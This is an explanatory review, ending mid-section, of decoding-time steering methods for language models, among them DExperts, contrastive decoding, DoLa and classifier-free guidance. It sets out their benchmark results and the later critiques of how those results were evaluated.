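The target model was GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters. For the expert and anti-expert, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 that were the same size or smaller, using online comments that people had labelled for a public competition. They trained the anti-expert on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic, and the expert on about 1.4 million that no annotator had marked as toxic. The expert mainly supplies a contrast in the same style of writing, so that the difference between the two models'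 predictions isolates toxicity.

They then used α = 2 to generate 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from the web. Perspective API, an automatic toxicity detector from Google's Jigsaw unit, scored each continuation from 0 to 1, and scores of 0.5 or more counted as toxic.

The DExperts paper measures fluency by the perplexity of the generated text under a larger model, GPT-2 XL. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a perplexity of 25 corresponds to a choice among 25 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity counts as more fluent. Diversity is the number of different three-token sequences divided by the length of the text.

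| Method | Average highest toxicity in 25 | Chance of at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.45 | 0.85 |
| PPLM (1,000 prompts only) | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.58 | 0.86 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 0.485 | 0.464 | 40.61 | 0.86 |
| Further pretraining on the least toxic web pages | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.21 | 0.84 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.03 | 0.83 |
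| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 0.191 | 52.02 | 0.73 |
| DExperts, small experts | 0.302 | 0.118 | 38.20 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, medium experts | 0.307 | 0.125 | 32.51 | 0.84 |
| DExperts, large experts | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 | 0.84 |

The chance that at least one of a prompt's 25 continuations was toxic fell from 0.520 to 0.128 with large experts and to 0.118 with small ones. This measure is strict because a single toxic continuation counts as a failure. If every continuation had the same independent chance of being toxic, 0.520 would correspond to a chance of about 2.9% per continuation, and 0.128 to about 0.5%.

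Generating text with the non-toxic expert alone barely reduced toxicity. Subtracting the anti-expert from GPT-2 without adding the expert lowered the chance of toxic output to 0.191, so most of the reduction comes from the subtraction. Adding the expert lowered toxicity further and restored much of the fluency and diversity lost to the subtraction.

The experts' size had little effect on toxicity. Small experts, with 124 million parameters each, raised perplexity more than large ones but ran faster. Generating a 20-token continuation took 0.186 seconds with small experts and 0.334 with large ones, compared with 0.094 for GPT-2 Large alone and 25.39 for PPLM.

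In the human evaluation, raters compared pairs of continuations of 120 prompts. They judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 10% more often than the reverse, and equally fluent. They also judged it less toxic more often than the reverse when comparing it with PPLM, GeDi and the further-pretrained model. Most GPT-2 continuations are harmless to begin with, so steering could make a visible difference in few pairs, and the advantage over GPT-2 looks small beside the automatic results.

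Liu and colleagues also tested DExperts with little training data, using an expert and an anti-expert trained on 40,960 tokens each, or about 650 comments. Training took roughly three minutes on one graphics processor. On a subset of 1,000 prompts, this pair reduced toxicity to about GeDi's level. Someone with their own definition of harmful language could therefore build an anti-expert from a few hundred examples.

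DExperts also steered GPT-3 Ada, which OpenAI offered only through an online service. The service returned just the 100 highest log-probabilities at each step, so DExperts adjusted and sampled from only those. The chance of a toxic continuation fell from 0.515 to 0.111, about the same as for GPT-2, even though the experts were GPT-2 models.

### Steering with an anti-expert alone

In the anti-expert-only variant, the target model also serves as the expert, so the rule becomes (1 + α) × target − α × anti-expert. This has the same form as classifier-free guidance, and the toxicity experiment used a guidance scale of γ = 3. The anti-expert is a separate model that has learned to produce the unwanted text, whereas image guidance subtracts the prediction of the same network without the condition.

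DExperts appeared some months before Ho and Salimans presented classifier-free guidance at a 2021 workshop, so the language-model methods did not simply derive from the image one. DExperts started from Hinton's products of experts, while classifier-free guidance started from Bayes' rule applied to a classifier. Image generation had influenced language-model steering earlier, though, when Dathathri and colleagues modelled PPLM on a 2017 image generator that combined a generative model with a classifier.

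The variant needs no examples of acceptable text, but it contrasts two models that differ in more than toxicity. GPT-2 predicts web pages in general and the anti-expert predicts online comments, so their difference also includes the style of comments. Liu and colleagues suggest that this weaker contrast explains the variant's higher perplexity and lower diversity in the table.

### The sentiment experiment

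For sentiment, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned one model on about 5,000 positive film reviews and another on a similar number of negative ones. They used the same pair to steer in both directions, with α = 3.2 for positive text and α = −3.2 for negative. They tested the method on neutral prompts, which GPT-2 Large had continued positively and negatively about equally often, and on prompts whose continuations had been almost all positive or almost all negative. They used an automatic classifier to count the positive continuations.

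| | Neutral prompts, steered to positive | Negative prompts, steered to positive | Neutral prompts, steered to negative | Positive prompts, steered to negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 50.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% | 99.1% |
| GeDi | 86.0% | 26.8% | 8.7% | 39.6% |
| DExperts, large experts | 94.5% | 36.4% | 3.8% | 36.0% |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 60.7% | 4.4% | 34.1% | 93.8% |

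Perplexity rose from about 29 to 46 in both directions. When the fine-tuned positive model was used alone, 43.8% of its continuations of negative prompts were positive, a higher share than with DExperts. But its perplexity was 64, and it tended to write about films whatever the subject of the prompt.

The anti-expert alone had worked well against toxicity but had little effect here. Most text is non-toxic, so moving away from toxic text is enough to make the output non-toxic. But text that isn't negative can be neutral, so steering toward positive text requires a model of positive text.

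### What the scores measure

Perspective API has known biases. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that hate-speech classifiers overestimate toxicity in text that mentions minority identities and in text by members of racial minorities. A method may therefore lower these scores partly by avoiding mentions of minority identities. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) found that automatic scores diverge from human judgements of toxicity and that a classifier's biases can pass into the model it helps to detoxify. Once the scores are very low, according to the paper, further optimisation may worsen these side effects without making the text less toxic to readers.

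The experts and the detector also learned from similar material, since Perspective API was trained on comments that people had labelled. This raises the suspicion that a method can improve its score by exploiting the detector's errors, as Ho and Salimans suspected with image metrics. The human ratings are stronger evidence because they do not depend on the detector, although they cover only 120 prompts.

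Perplexity is no more reliable as a measure of fluency. It measures how predictable a text is to another model, and steering deliberately makes the model choose less predictable tokens. Dathathri and colleagues noted that others had questioned its use for open-ended text. When they steered sentiment without selecting the best of several samples, perplexity hardly changed, from 42.1 to 41.8, but the human fluency rating fell from 3.54 to 2.79 out of 5. DExperts had higher perplexity than GPT-2 but equal human ratings. *Fine-Grained Detoxification via Instance-Level Prefixes for Large Language Models* (2024) also reports that human raters found its method's text more fluent than a competitor's, although the automatic measure had ranked it lower.

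Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, compared perplexity with a fluency score called SLOR, which subtracts the words' log-probability without context so that rare words don't lower a text's score. Across all the systems they tested for sentiment control, the two measures were almost uncorrelated. The disagreement came almost entirely from two large chat models, Falcon 40B and Llama 2 70B. Without them, the correlation was −0.98, which is near-perfect agreement because low perplexity and high SLOR both count as good. By SLOR's standard, perplexity may therefore be adequate for ranking methods built on older models such as GPT-2, but it is misleading when the comparison includes chat models.

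### Attribute control in 2025 and 2026

GPT-2 and GPT-3 date from 2019 and 2020, before developers routinely trained models to follow instructions and avoid abuse. Recent papers on attribute control mostly use DExperts as a standard baseline or mention it as background. *C³TG* (2025), a framework for controlling several attributes at once, describes DExperts but does not re-run it.

Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) directly replicated the method in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, using the original toxicity models to steer GPT-2 Small with α = 1.5 and one continuation per prompt. The share of toxic continuations fell from 4.2% to zero. On prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of hateful statements without slurs or swearing, 1.5% of the steered continuations were toxic. They interpret this as a gap in the method's robustness and suggest that the anti-expert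 had seen too little hate speech of this kind. But they did not report how often unsteered GPT-2 produces toxic text on the same prompts, and they relied on Perspective API, which they say is weak at detecting implicit toxicity.

Surana and colleagues also measured a roughly tenfold slowdown, from 0.2 to 2.0 seconds per continuation. Three models of equal size should take about three times as long as one, and the original experiments found a factor of two to four, so much of this slowdown probably comes from the implementation. The ToxiGen prompts took another 60% longer, which may simply be because the limit was 30 new tokens instead of 20. Surana and colleagues attribute the extra time to the difficulty of finding safe continuations, but the arithmetic takes no longer for a difficult prompt than for an easy one of the same length.

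In their comparison of 12 systems, Lorandi and Belz report a success rate of 50.5% for DExperts on neutral sentiment prompts, against 95.4% in the original work. Their appendix lists α = 0.0 for DExperts, a setting at which the difference between the experts has no effect, so the result does not test the method. Unsteered GPT-2 should score 50% on these prompts, because they were chosen to lead equally often to positive and negative text.

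The same comparison suggests why expert models are now less necessary for controlling attributes. When simply instructed to, Llama 2 70B Chat produced the requested sentiment 90.7% of the time, close to GeDi's 91.2%. GeDi was much better at producing the requested topic (84.0% against 55.6%) and used about 9 gigabytes of memory instead of 138. The comparison includes no newer chat models, which have improved greatly since Llama 2 came out in 2023.

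Base models still benefit from steering. An and colleagues compared DExperts with their own method, SWAI, on base versions of Llama 3.1 and 3.2. SWAI needs no helper models. It uses a labelled collection of text to score how characteristic each token is of a given kind of text, such as polite text. At each step, it adds a fixed bonus to the logits of the most characteristic tokens among those that are already likely. GPT-4o judged the results.

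| | Prompting | DExperts | SWAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness, accuracy (Llama 3.1 8B) | 56.7% | 68.8% | 77.2% |
| Politeness, perplexity (Llama 3.1 8B) | 18.6 | 15.6 | 25.9 |
| Toxicity, accuracy | 50.3% | 76.9% | 78.3% |
| Toxicity, F1 | 0.010 | 0.585 | 0.552 |

On toxicity, DExperts was slightly behind SWAI in accuracy but ahead on F1, a score that balances false alarms against misses. SWAI was clearly ahead on politeness but had higher perplexity. It also led on reading level, with 84.5% against 35.1%, but the other statistics for DExperts have a pattern that arises when all the texts share one target level or all receive the same rating. That comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well DExperts can separate reading levels. SWAI's results suggest that a table of word statistics can replace two fine-tuned models when an attribute depends largely on vocabulary.

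Liu and colleagues noted in 2021 that their rule could combine several experts and anti-experts, but it used the same α for every token. *DLLG* (2026) combines the logits of several specialised models from one family and learns how much weight to give each model at every token. It learns these weights without token-level labels, using only whether each model's complete answer to a question was correct.

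## Contrastive decoding: subtracting a small model from a large one

The anti-expert in DExperts had to be trained on labelled examples of the unwanted kind of text. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) skipped this training. Its goal was better writing in general, so it used an ordinary small language model, called the "amateur", as the anti-expert.

Contrastive decoding is meant to fix two faults in generated text. If a program always picks the most probable continuation, the text repeats itself. With this method, GPT-2 XL had a repeat rate of 71% for four-token sequences. If the program samples instead, an unlucky choice can lead the text off its subject. Both faults are worse in small models. When a small and a large model both rank a repeated word first, the large one often gives it a lower probability, which leaves some for better words. Text that is much more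 probable under the large model than under the small one should therefore be better than text that is merely probable.

Li and colleagues tested this idea on Wikipedia text. The large model gave repetitive text the highest average log-probability per token, at −0.79, compared with −2.93 for sampled text and −3.20 for human writing. Subtracting the small model's log-probabilities reversed the order, giving 0.62 for human writing, 0.59 for sampled text and 0.21 for repetitive text. The difference is therefore good at detecting repetition, but it barely separates sampled text from human writing.

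### The objective and the plausibility constraint

Contrastive decoding looks for the continuation that maximises

log-probability under the expert − log-probability under the anti-expert

This objective is a sum over tokens, so each candidate token gets the score log(expert's probability ÷ anti-expert's probability). Unlike the DExperts rule, it has no target term, which amounts to letting α grow without limit. The score depends only on the ratio, however improbable the token is, and this leads to two kinds of error.

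One problem with subtracting the small model's predictions is that it can reward nonsense. In an example from the paper, the large model gives the token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ and the small model gives it 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. Both probabilities are negligible, but the first is nearly 40,000 times the second. The logarithm of that ratio, 10.6, is the highest score of any token.

Subtracting the small model's predictions can also penalise obvious continuations. The tokenizer splits "unicorn" into "unic" and "orn". After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so its score, the log of the ratio of the two probabilities, is only 0.0006, much lower than the scores of bad continuations.

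Li and colleagues repaired both errors with the plausibility constraint. Before any subtraction, the program discards every token that fails this test:

expert's probability ≥ 0.1 × expert's highest probability for any token

The cut-off depends on how certain the large model is. After "unic" it is about 0.099. The tokens other than "orn" have a combined probability of about 0.01, so only "orn" passes and its low score no longer matters. The probability of "NetMessage" is millions of times below the cut-off. In the same example, the correct continuation is "1961", which has a probability of 0.1 under the large model. A token that probable always passes, and "1961" then scores higher than "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", which would only repeat earlier words.

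The program applies this scoring in a beam search, which extends several partial texts at once (five in the experiments) and keeps the best. Li and colleagues also gave the small model only the last token of the prompt, so that text connected to the rest of the prompt would score higher. This restriction made little difference to human raters' judgments.

### Results with GPT-2 and OPT

The experts were GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and Meta's OPT-13B, with 13 billion. The anti-experts were the smallest models of the same families, with about 125 million parameters each. All four are base models. The prompts were the first 32 words of news articles, Wikipedia articles and stories, and the continuations were 256 tokens long.

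Three automatic scores measured the results, and higher is better for each. Diversity falls when a text repeats short sequences. MAUVE measures how closely a set of generated texts resembles a set of human-written texts. Coherence is the similarity between numerical representations of the prompt and its continuation. The table gives the scores for stories.

| Model and method | Diversity | MAUVE | Coherence |
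|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, most probable text | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| GPT-2 XL, nucleus sampling | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| GPT-2 XL, contrastive decoding | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| OPT-13B, most probable text | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| OPT-13B, nucleus sampling | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| OPT-13B, contrastive decoding | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.62 |

Contrastive decoding had the best MAUVE and coherence scores in all three domains. It usually reduced diversity slightly, with the largest drop on stories. Without the plausibility constraint, GPT-2 XL's MAUVE score fell from 0.92 to 0.01.

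Human raters compared pairs of continuations. On average, they preferred contrastive decoding 2.6 times as often as nucleus sampling for coherence, and 1.4 times as often for fluency. The fluency result was less consistent, and for GPT-2 XL's stories, raters favoured nucleus sampling in 49.0% of fluency judgements and contrastive decoding in 40.4%.

The method did not work for summarisation, where using a small summarisation model as the anti-expert gave worse summaries than an ordinary search for the most probable text. The most probable outputs of large and small summarisation models are both good, so the small model's predictions are not errors to remove.

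### How weak the anti-expert should be

When Li and colleagues paired GPT-2 models of different sizes, the text improved as the gap in size widened, with the best results from pairing the largest model with the smallest. Using the same model in both roles produced highly repetitive text, because the two sets of predictions had no useful difference. An anti-expert larger than the expert also gave poor results.

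But a weak model does not always make a good anti-expert. A trigram model predicts each word from counts of three-word sequences and is far weaker than any GPT-2 model. Using one as the anti-expert gave a MAUVE score of only 0.73. Li and colleagues attribute this to the trigram model making mistakes that the large model does not, so subtracting its predictions does not correct the large model's faults. Autoguidance for images later turned out to also need a weak model that shares the strong model's faults.

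The gap between the two models also matters when the contrast is used in training. *LightReasoner* (2025) compares an expert model with an amateur model to find the roughly 20% of tokens on which reasoning most depends, then trains the expert on the contrast at those tokens. The benefit shrank as the two models' expertise became more similar.

### The comparison with contrastive search

Within weeks, Su and Xu (2022), in *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding*, compared the method with a rival that needs only one model. Contrastive search, which Su had helped to develop, takes the few most probable tokens at each step and scores each one as

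0.4 × its probability − 0.6 × its greatest similarity to any earlier token

The similarity is between the model's internal representations of the tokens, so the second term penalises repetition directly.

Four graders read continuations by GPT-2 XL and chose the one more likely to be by a human.

| | Preferred contrastive search | Preferred contrastive decoding | MAUVE, contrastive search | MAUVE, contrastive decoding |
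|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 68.5% | 29.5% | 84.1 | 92.2 |
| Wikipedia | 65.0% | 33.0% | 78.0 | 91.5 |
| Stories | 67.0% | 32.0% | 84.7 | 93.2 |

The graders and MAUVE disagreed in every domain. Su and Xu conclude that MAUVE does not reflect human preferences, which weakens one of the main automatic results for contrastive decoding. Their coherence score, on which contrastive search also won, is no better as evidence because, like perplexity, it rewards predictable text. Greedy search scored best on it, even though its output was almost entirely repetition.

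The human preference is harder to dismiss, even though an inventor of one of the methods ran the test. It suggests that a direct penalty on repetition, with no second model, can improve GPT-2's writing at least as much as contrastive decoding does. This is consistent with the finding that contrastive decoding beats nucleus sampling.

### Contrastive decoding for reasoning

Arithmetic problems have right answers, so testing on them avoids this dispute about how to judge text. Sean O'Brien and Mike Lewis, a co-author of the original paper, tested the method this way in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They restored the target term and used the large model as both target and expert, as in the anti-expert-only variant of DExperts.

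The plausibility constraint stayed at 0.1, and the program picked the highest-scoring token at each step. The experts were base models from LLaMA 1, which Meta released in 2023, and the anti-expert was a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the same design and training data. The prompts contained eight worked examples to make the models write out their steps (chain of thought). The table shows GSM8K scores in per cent for each expert size.

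| α | 7B expert | 13B expert | 30B expert | 65B expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no contrast) | 10.7 | 17.0 | 35.2 | 51.0 |
| 0.25 | 11.5 | 21.0 | 40.0 | 57.7 |
| 0.5 | 13.6 | 22.9 | 43.4 | 56.8 |
| 1 | 11.0 | 20.4 | 42.0 | 44.6 |

Moderate contrast helped at every model size, but at α = 1 the largest model did worse than with no contrast. Running the small model and generating slightly longer answers together added only about 3% to the computation.

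The choice of anti-expert mattered as much as α. A fully trained 7B model lowered the 65B model's score to 49.9%, but a checkpoint of the same 7B model from a tenth of the way through training raised it to 57.0%. The anti-expert must therefore lack the skill in question, but it does not have to be small. O'Brien and Lewis also used the large model itself as the anti-expert, with wrong worked examples in its prompt. This raised the score only slightly, to 52.0%, partly because the bad examples did little damage to the model's reasoning.

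Contrastive decoding did not help on every task. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the 65B model's accuracy went from 10.6% to 10.3%. On GSM8K, there was no consistent improvement when the model answered without writing out its steps. O'Brien and Lewis suggest that the method amplifies what the large model has learned better than the small one, so it helps little when neither can do the task. Accuracy on TriviaQA, which tests factual recall with quiz questions, fell slightly, from 72.2% to 69.9%. Accuracy on commonsense questions also fell with the smaller experts.

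It is less clear why the method helps. In 100 GSM8K answers, contrastive decoding reduced misunderstandings from 24 to 21 and missing steps from 22 to 20, but arithmetic errors rose from 4 to 8. These counts are too small to establish much. In a larger comparison of sampled answers, contrastive decoding copied less from the question. O'Brien and Lewis think this may be related to the improvement, since copied text adds nothing to a solution.

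### DoLa: contrasting layers inside one model

*DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) also tested contrastive decoding on LLaMA 1, but with the 7B model as the anti-expert. The 65B model's GSM8K score fell from 51.2% to 44.0%, consistent with O'Brien and Lewis's warning about 7B. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the 33B model answered "I have no comment" 62.7% of the time, up from 38.1%. The prompt mentions this reply as an option, and the 33B model follows instructions better than the 7B one, so subtraction apparently amplified the difference in instruction-following along with any difference in knowledge.

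DoLa takes the anti-expert from inside the large model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and normally only the last layer's output is converted into logits. Converting an earlier layer's output in the same way gives a rough prediction. In Chuang and colleagues' example, the question asks for the capital of Washington state. "Seattle" has a high probability in all the layers, while the correct answer, "Olympia", gains probability only in the later ones. Subtracting an early layer's prediction from the last layer's should therefore favour "Olympia".

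At each token, DoLa proceeds as follows:

1. It computes predictions from the last layer and from a set of candidate earlier layers.
2. It picks the earlier layer whose prediction differs most from the last layer's.
3. It applies the plausibility constraint, again at 0.1, to the last layer's prediction.
4. It scores the remaining tokens by the difference in log-probability between the two layers.

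This adds only 1–8% to the time per token. On MC2, a TruthfulQA measure of the share of probability given to true answers, LLaMA-7B rose from 40.6% to 63.8%. GSM8K scores improved by about two points for the larger models.

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, repeated the test on ten models and found a scoring error in the original. It had summed DoLa's raw differences over an answer's tokens without first using a softmax to normalise them into log-probabilities, so an answer's length could distort its score. Correcting this lowered LLaMA-7B's MC2 from 0.64 to 0.52, still well above the 0.41 it reached without DoLa. The other models mostly did not benefit, even though they searched for the best settings for each. The table includes FACTOR, a test of choosing the factually correct continuation of a news text.

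| Model | MC2, plain | MC2, DoLa | FACTOR, plain | FACTOR, DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 0.41 | 0.52 | 58% | 63% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.37 | 0.52 | 51% | 48% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.44 | 72% | 73% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.48 | 0.48 | 76% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.49 | 0.49 | 76% | 76% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.56 | 0.56 | 85% | 86% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.58 | 0.51 | 69% | 68% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.63 | 0.46 | 82% | 82% |

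Da Silva and colleagues found the likely cause by tracking the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers through the layers. Both stayed low and then rose sharply at the same layer, so an early layer contains little information to distinguish the two, contrary to what the "Seattle" and "Olympia" example suggests.

*Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026) nevertheless reports that DoLa raised Mistral 7B's MC2 from 48.0% to 56.3% and Gemma 7B's from 47.5% to 57.7%. For Mistral, the score without DoLa almost exactly matches Da Silva and colleagues', and only the score with DoLa differs. Sakai and colleagues followed DoLa's original evaluation protocol, so the disputed scoring may well explain the difference. Until someone settles that, these gains are weak evidence that DoLa works on later models.

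### How much the plausibility constraint does by itself

Models that describe images often mention objects that aren't there. Several methods try to prevent this by running the model again on a degraded input and subtracting the second prediction from the first. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) adds noise to the image, and self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the least informative parts of it. The subtraction is meant to remove what the model would predict without the image.

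Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, argue that the reported improvements have other causes. They studied a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an image contains a mobile phone. In one case the model gave the correct answer, "No", a probability of 91.2%, so ordinary sampling would wrongly answer "Yes" 8.8% of the time. The plausibility constraint sets a cut-off of 9.12%, which removes "Yes" and guarantees the right answer before any subtraction. They found that the constraint alone produced nearly all the improvement over sampling.

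In tests with greedy decoding, where the constraint cannot help, the subtraction mainly changed answers from "No" to "Yes". VCD raised accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6% on a set where the model had said "Yes" too rarely, and lowered it from 80.9% to 78.0% on a set where it had said "Yes" too often. Asking the model to answer "Yes" where possible gave similar gains.

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) extended the criticism to free-form descriptions and newer models in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that mention an object that isn't in the image.

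| | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD, with constraint | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID, with constraint | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Constraint alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

On the two newer models, the constraint did better without the subtraction than with it, and greedy decoding was best throughout. When Bendre and colleagues then replaced VCD's logit difference on LLaVA with random noise of matching size, the error rate fell from 57.2% to 51.4%. Their analysis of LLaVA suggests a possible reason. Even with a corrupted input, the model's internal state indicated quite reliably whether the object was present, so this information is on both sides of the subtraction and largely cancels.

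This criticism does not apply directly to the original method. In open-ended writing, the most probable text was by far the worst, so moving closer to it cannot explain the improvement. O'Brien and Lewis used greedy decoding as their baseline for the main GSM8K results. When they sampled many answers and took the majority, the constraint alone gave no benefit, but full contrastive decoding raised the 65B model's score from 68.0% to 74.0% with 20 answers.

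### Instruction-tuned and reasoning models

O'Brien and Lewis did not settle how contrastive decoding affects large tuned models. The one tuned family they tried, Google's FLAN-T5, improved only from 16.4% to 17.4% on GSM8K. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) cites their work and still lists contrastive decoding as a way to improve reasoning, but later methods have often changed what the model is contrasted with. One method it describes, Distillation Contrastive Decoding, replaces the separate small model with contrasting prompts and techniques that weaken the model, such as dropout.

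Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking by Subtraction*, applied contrastive decoding to current reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Their method intervenes only where the model is uncertain about the next token. The anti-expert is the same model reading a copy of its own reasoning in which meaningless placeholders replace the tokens it had been most confident about. On competition mathematics, this improved accuracy by about 3–5% over ordinary sampling for Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

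The damaged copy's predictions are flatter, and Tang and colleagues note that subtracting them sharpens the main prediction. Lowering the temperature also sharpens predictions, so some of the gain may come from less random sampling at difficult points, much as the constraint accounted for gains in image description.

Luo and Chen (2026), in *DoubtLess*, brought back the small model but gave it a different job. Qwen3-0.6B reads the reasoning of Qwen3-32B, a model about 50 times its size, under two instructions. One asks it to go straight to the answer and the other to double-check every step. The rule at each step of the reasoning is

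new logits = large model + 5 × (small model told to be brief − small model told to be thorough)

Only tokens within the top 95% of the large model's probability can be selected, which makes such a high α usable. The token that ends the reasoning keeps its logit from the large model.

Across seven benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, the reasoning became 31% shorter. Accuracy fell from 70.8% to 69.9%, which Luo and Chen treat as unchanged. Between 65% and 89% of the tokens saved would have come after the correct answer, when the model would have been rechecking it. The small model doesn't need to be able to solve the problem, because whether a sentence starts another round of checking depends largely on its form.

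Asking Qwen3-32B to be brief worked nearly as well as the contrast. The contrast had a clearer advantage on two other model families. It cut EXAONE-4.0's reasoning by 25% and Granite-4.2's by 40%, compared with 8% and 14% for the request alone.

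## Classifier-free guidance applied to language model prompts

The small model in *DoubtLess* supplies both sides of the contrast by reading the same reasoning under two instructions. If the target model supplies both sides itself, once with a prompt and once without it, the result is classifier-free guidance for text. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, carried the formula over from image diffusion and tested it on language models with up to 65 billion parameters. Sanchez, Spangher and colleagues (2024) presented a revised version at ICML, a machine-learning conference. The models they tested came out between 2019 and 2023, so the scores below are history. The rule is:

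new logits = unprompted + γ × (prompted − unprompted)

At γ = 0 the model ignores the prompt, at γ = 1 it behaves as usual, and above 1 it follows the prompt more strongly than it normally would. The prompted prediction is both target and expert, the unprompted prediction is the anti-expert, and α is γ − 1. Each token takes four steps:

1. The model reads the prompt and the text so far, and computes its logits.
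2. It reads the text so far without the prompt, and computes its logits again.
3. The program combines the two sets by the rule above.
4. It applies softmax, picks a token and appends it to both versions of the text.

At γ = 1.5, the rule multiplies each token's prompted probability by the square root of the ratio between its prompted and unprompted probabilities. If a token's probability is 0.2 with the prompt and 0.05 without it, the multiplier is 2.

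For the prompt "The dragon flew over Paris, France", Sanchez and colleagues ranked the vocabulary at each step by the difference between the two predictions. Words about dragons, flying and Paris landmarks ranked near the top, while years such as 1913 and places such as Queensland ranked near the bottom. Fragments such as "neigh" and "omin" also ranked high, but they do little harm at γ = 1.5 because the prompted probability still mostly determines the result.

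### Why no special training is needed

An image diffusion model can predict without a label only because its developers hid the label in some of the training examples. Language models don't need this extra step. Developers train them on passages of limited length, many of which start partway through a document, so the models can also continue an answer whose prompt is missing.

Without the prompt, the model has no input from which to predict the first token of the answer, so in the benchmark tests Sanchez and colleagues kept the prompt's last token in the "unprompted" version. For answers of one or two tokens, guidance therefore favours words that are more likely given the whole prompt than given its last token alone.

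Others had already used similar rules for narrower purposes. An appendix to the ICML version lists coherence boosting, a 2022 method by Malkin and colleagues that contrasts a model's prediction from the full text with its prediction from a shortened one. They found that the prediction from the shortened text should usually get a negative weight, because models rely too much on the most recent words.

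### Negative prompts

The anti-expert can also be the model's prediction under a different prompt, called a negative prompt:

new logits = negative-prompt prediction + γ × (prompted − negative-prompt prediction)

Negative prompts come from image generation, where users list what they don't want, such as "low resolution". In PREADD, a 2023 method by Pei and colleagues, the negative prompt is the user's prompt with toxic or biased text added in front. The logit arithmetic steers the output away from the model's predictions for that negative prompt.

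A negative prompt can be a neutral instruction. Sanchez and colleagues used one to make chatbots follow their system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. The default system prompt told the model to "write an appropriate response", and they edited it by replacing "appropriate" with another word, such as "sad". Using the default as the negative prompt cancels most of what the two prompts have in common and leaves the effect of the changed word. DExperts had used a non-toxic expert for a similar reason, to cancel the style of online comments and isolate toxicity.

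They tested this with GPT4All-J, an early open chatbot. For random pairs of 25 system prompts and 46 user questions, it wrote one answer without guidance and one with a guidance strength (γ) between 1 and 6. Volunteers compared the two without knowing which was which. At γ = 3, they judged the guided answer better at following the system prompt in 75% of comparisons. They judged it more relevant to the user's question in 52%, so guidance did not visibly reduce relevance.

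The volunteers judged only how well each answer followed the system prompt, although the paper's abstract presents the 75% as a general preference for guidance. They cast 611 votes across six guidance strengths, or about 100 per strength if the votes were evenly spread. Because 75% is the best of six results from samples this small, the true advantage at γ = 3 is probably somewhat smaller.

### Benchmark results

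The main experiment covered 15 base models from three families (GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA 1) and nine benchmarks with short answers. The largest gains were on LAMBADA, where the model has to predict the last word of a passage. With γ = 1.5, LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 73.6% to 81.3%. This was higher than the 77.9% of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM, and in June 2023 it was the best published score without worked examples.

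LAMBADA suits classifier-free guidance unusually well because its passages are chosen so that people can guess the last word from the whole passage but not from the last sentence alone. Subtracting a prediction based on only the last token penalises words that are likely without the wider context.

Guidance reduced accuracy on other benchmarks. All 15 models did worse on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous word refers to. LLaMA-7B fell from 67.1% to 65.5%. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, LLaMA-7B fell from 56.0% to 52.7%, and the other LLaMA models and the larger Pythia models also lost accuracy. All four LLaMA models did worse on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Sanchez and colleagues describe the gains as consistent except on WinoGrande and the harder half of ARC, a set of science questions, and say that they do not know the reason for these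 exceptions. The losses on TriviaQA and BoolQ show that the gains were less consistent than they describe.

Some baselines also look wrong. Without guidance, LLaMA-7B scored 66.3% on the SciQ science questions, while a Pythia model with only 410 million parameters scored 72.1% and the next larger LLaMA scored 91.1%. Guidance raised LLaMA-7B's score to 75.4%, but part of that gain may come from offsetting a fault in the test set-up for that model.

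The 2023 version also tested guidance on machine translation. Guidance helped most at γ between 1.1 and 1.25, but it did not help when the prompt contained an example translation or when the model was mT0, which is fine-tuned to follow instructions.

### The comparison with models of twice the size
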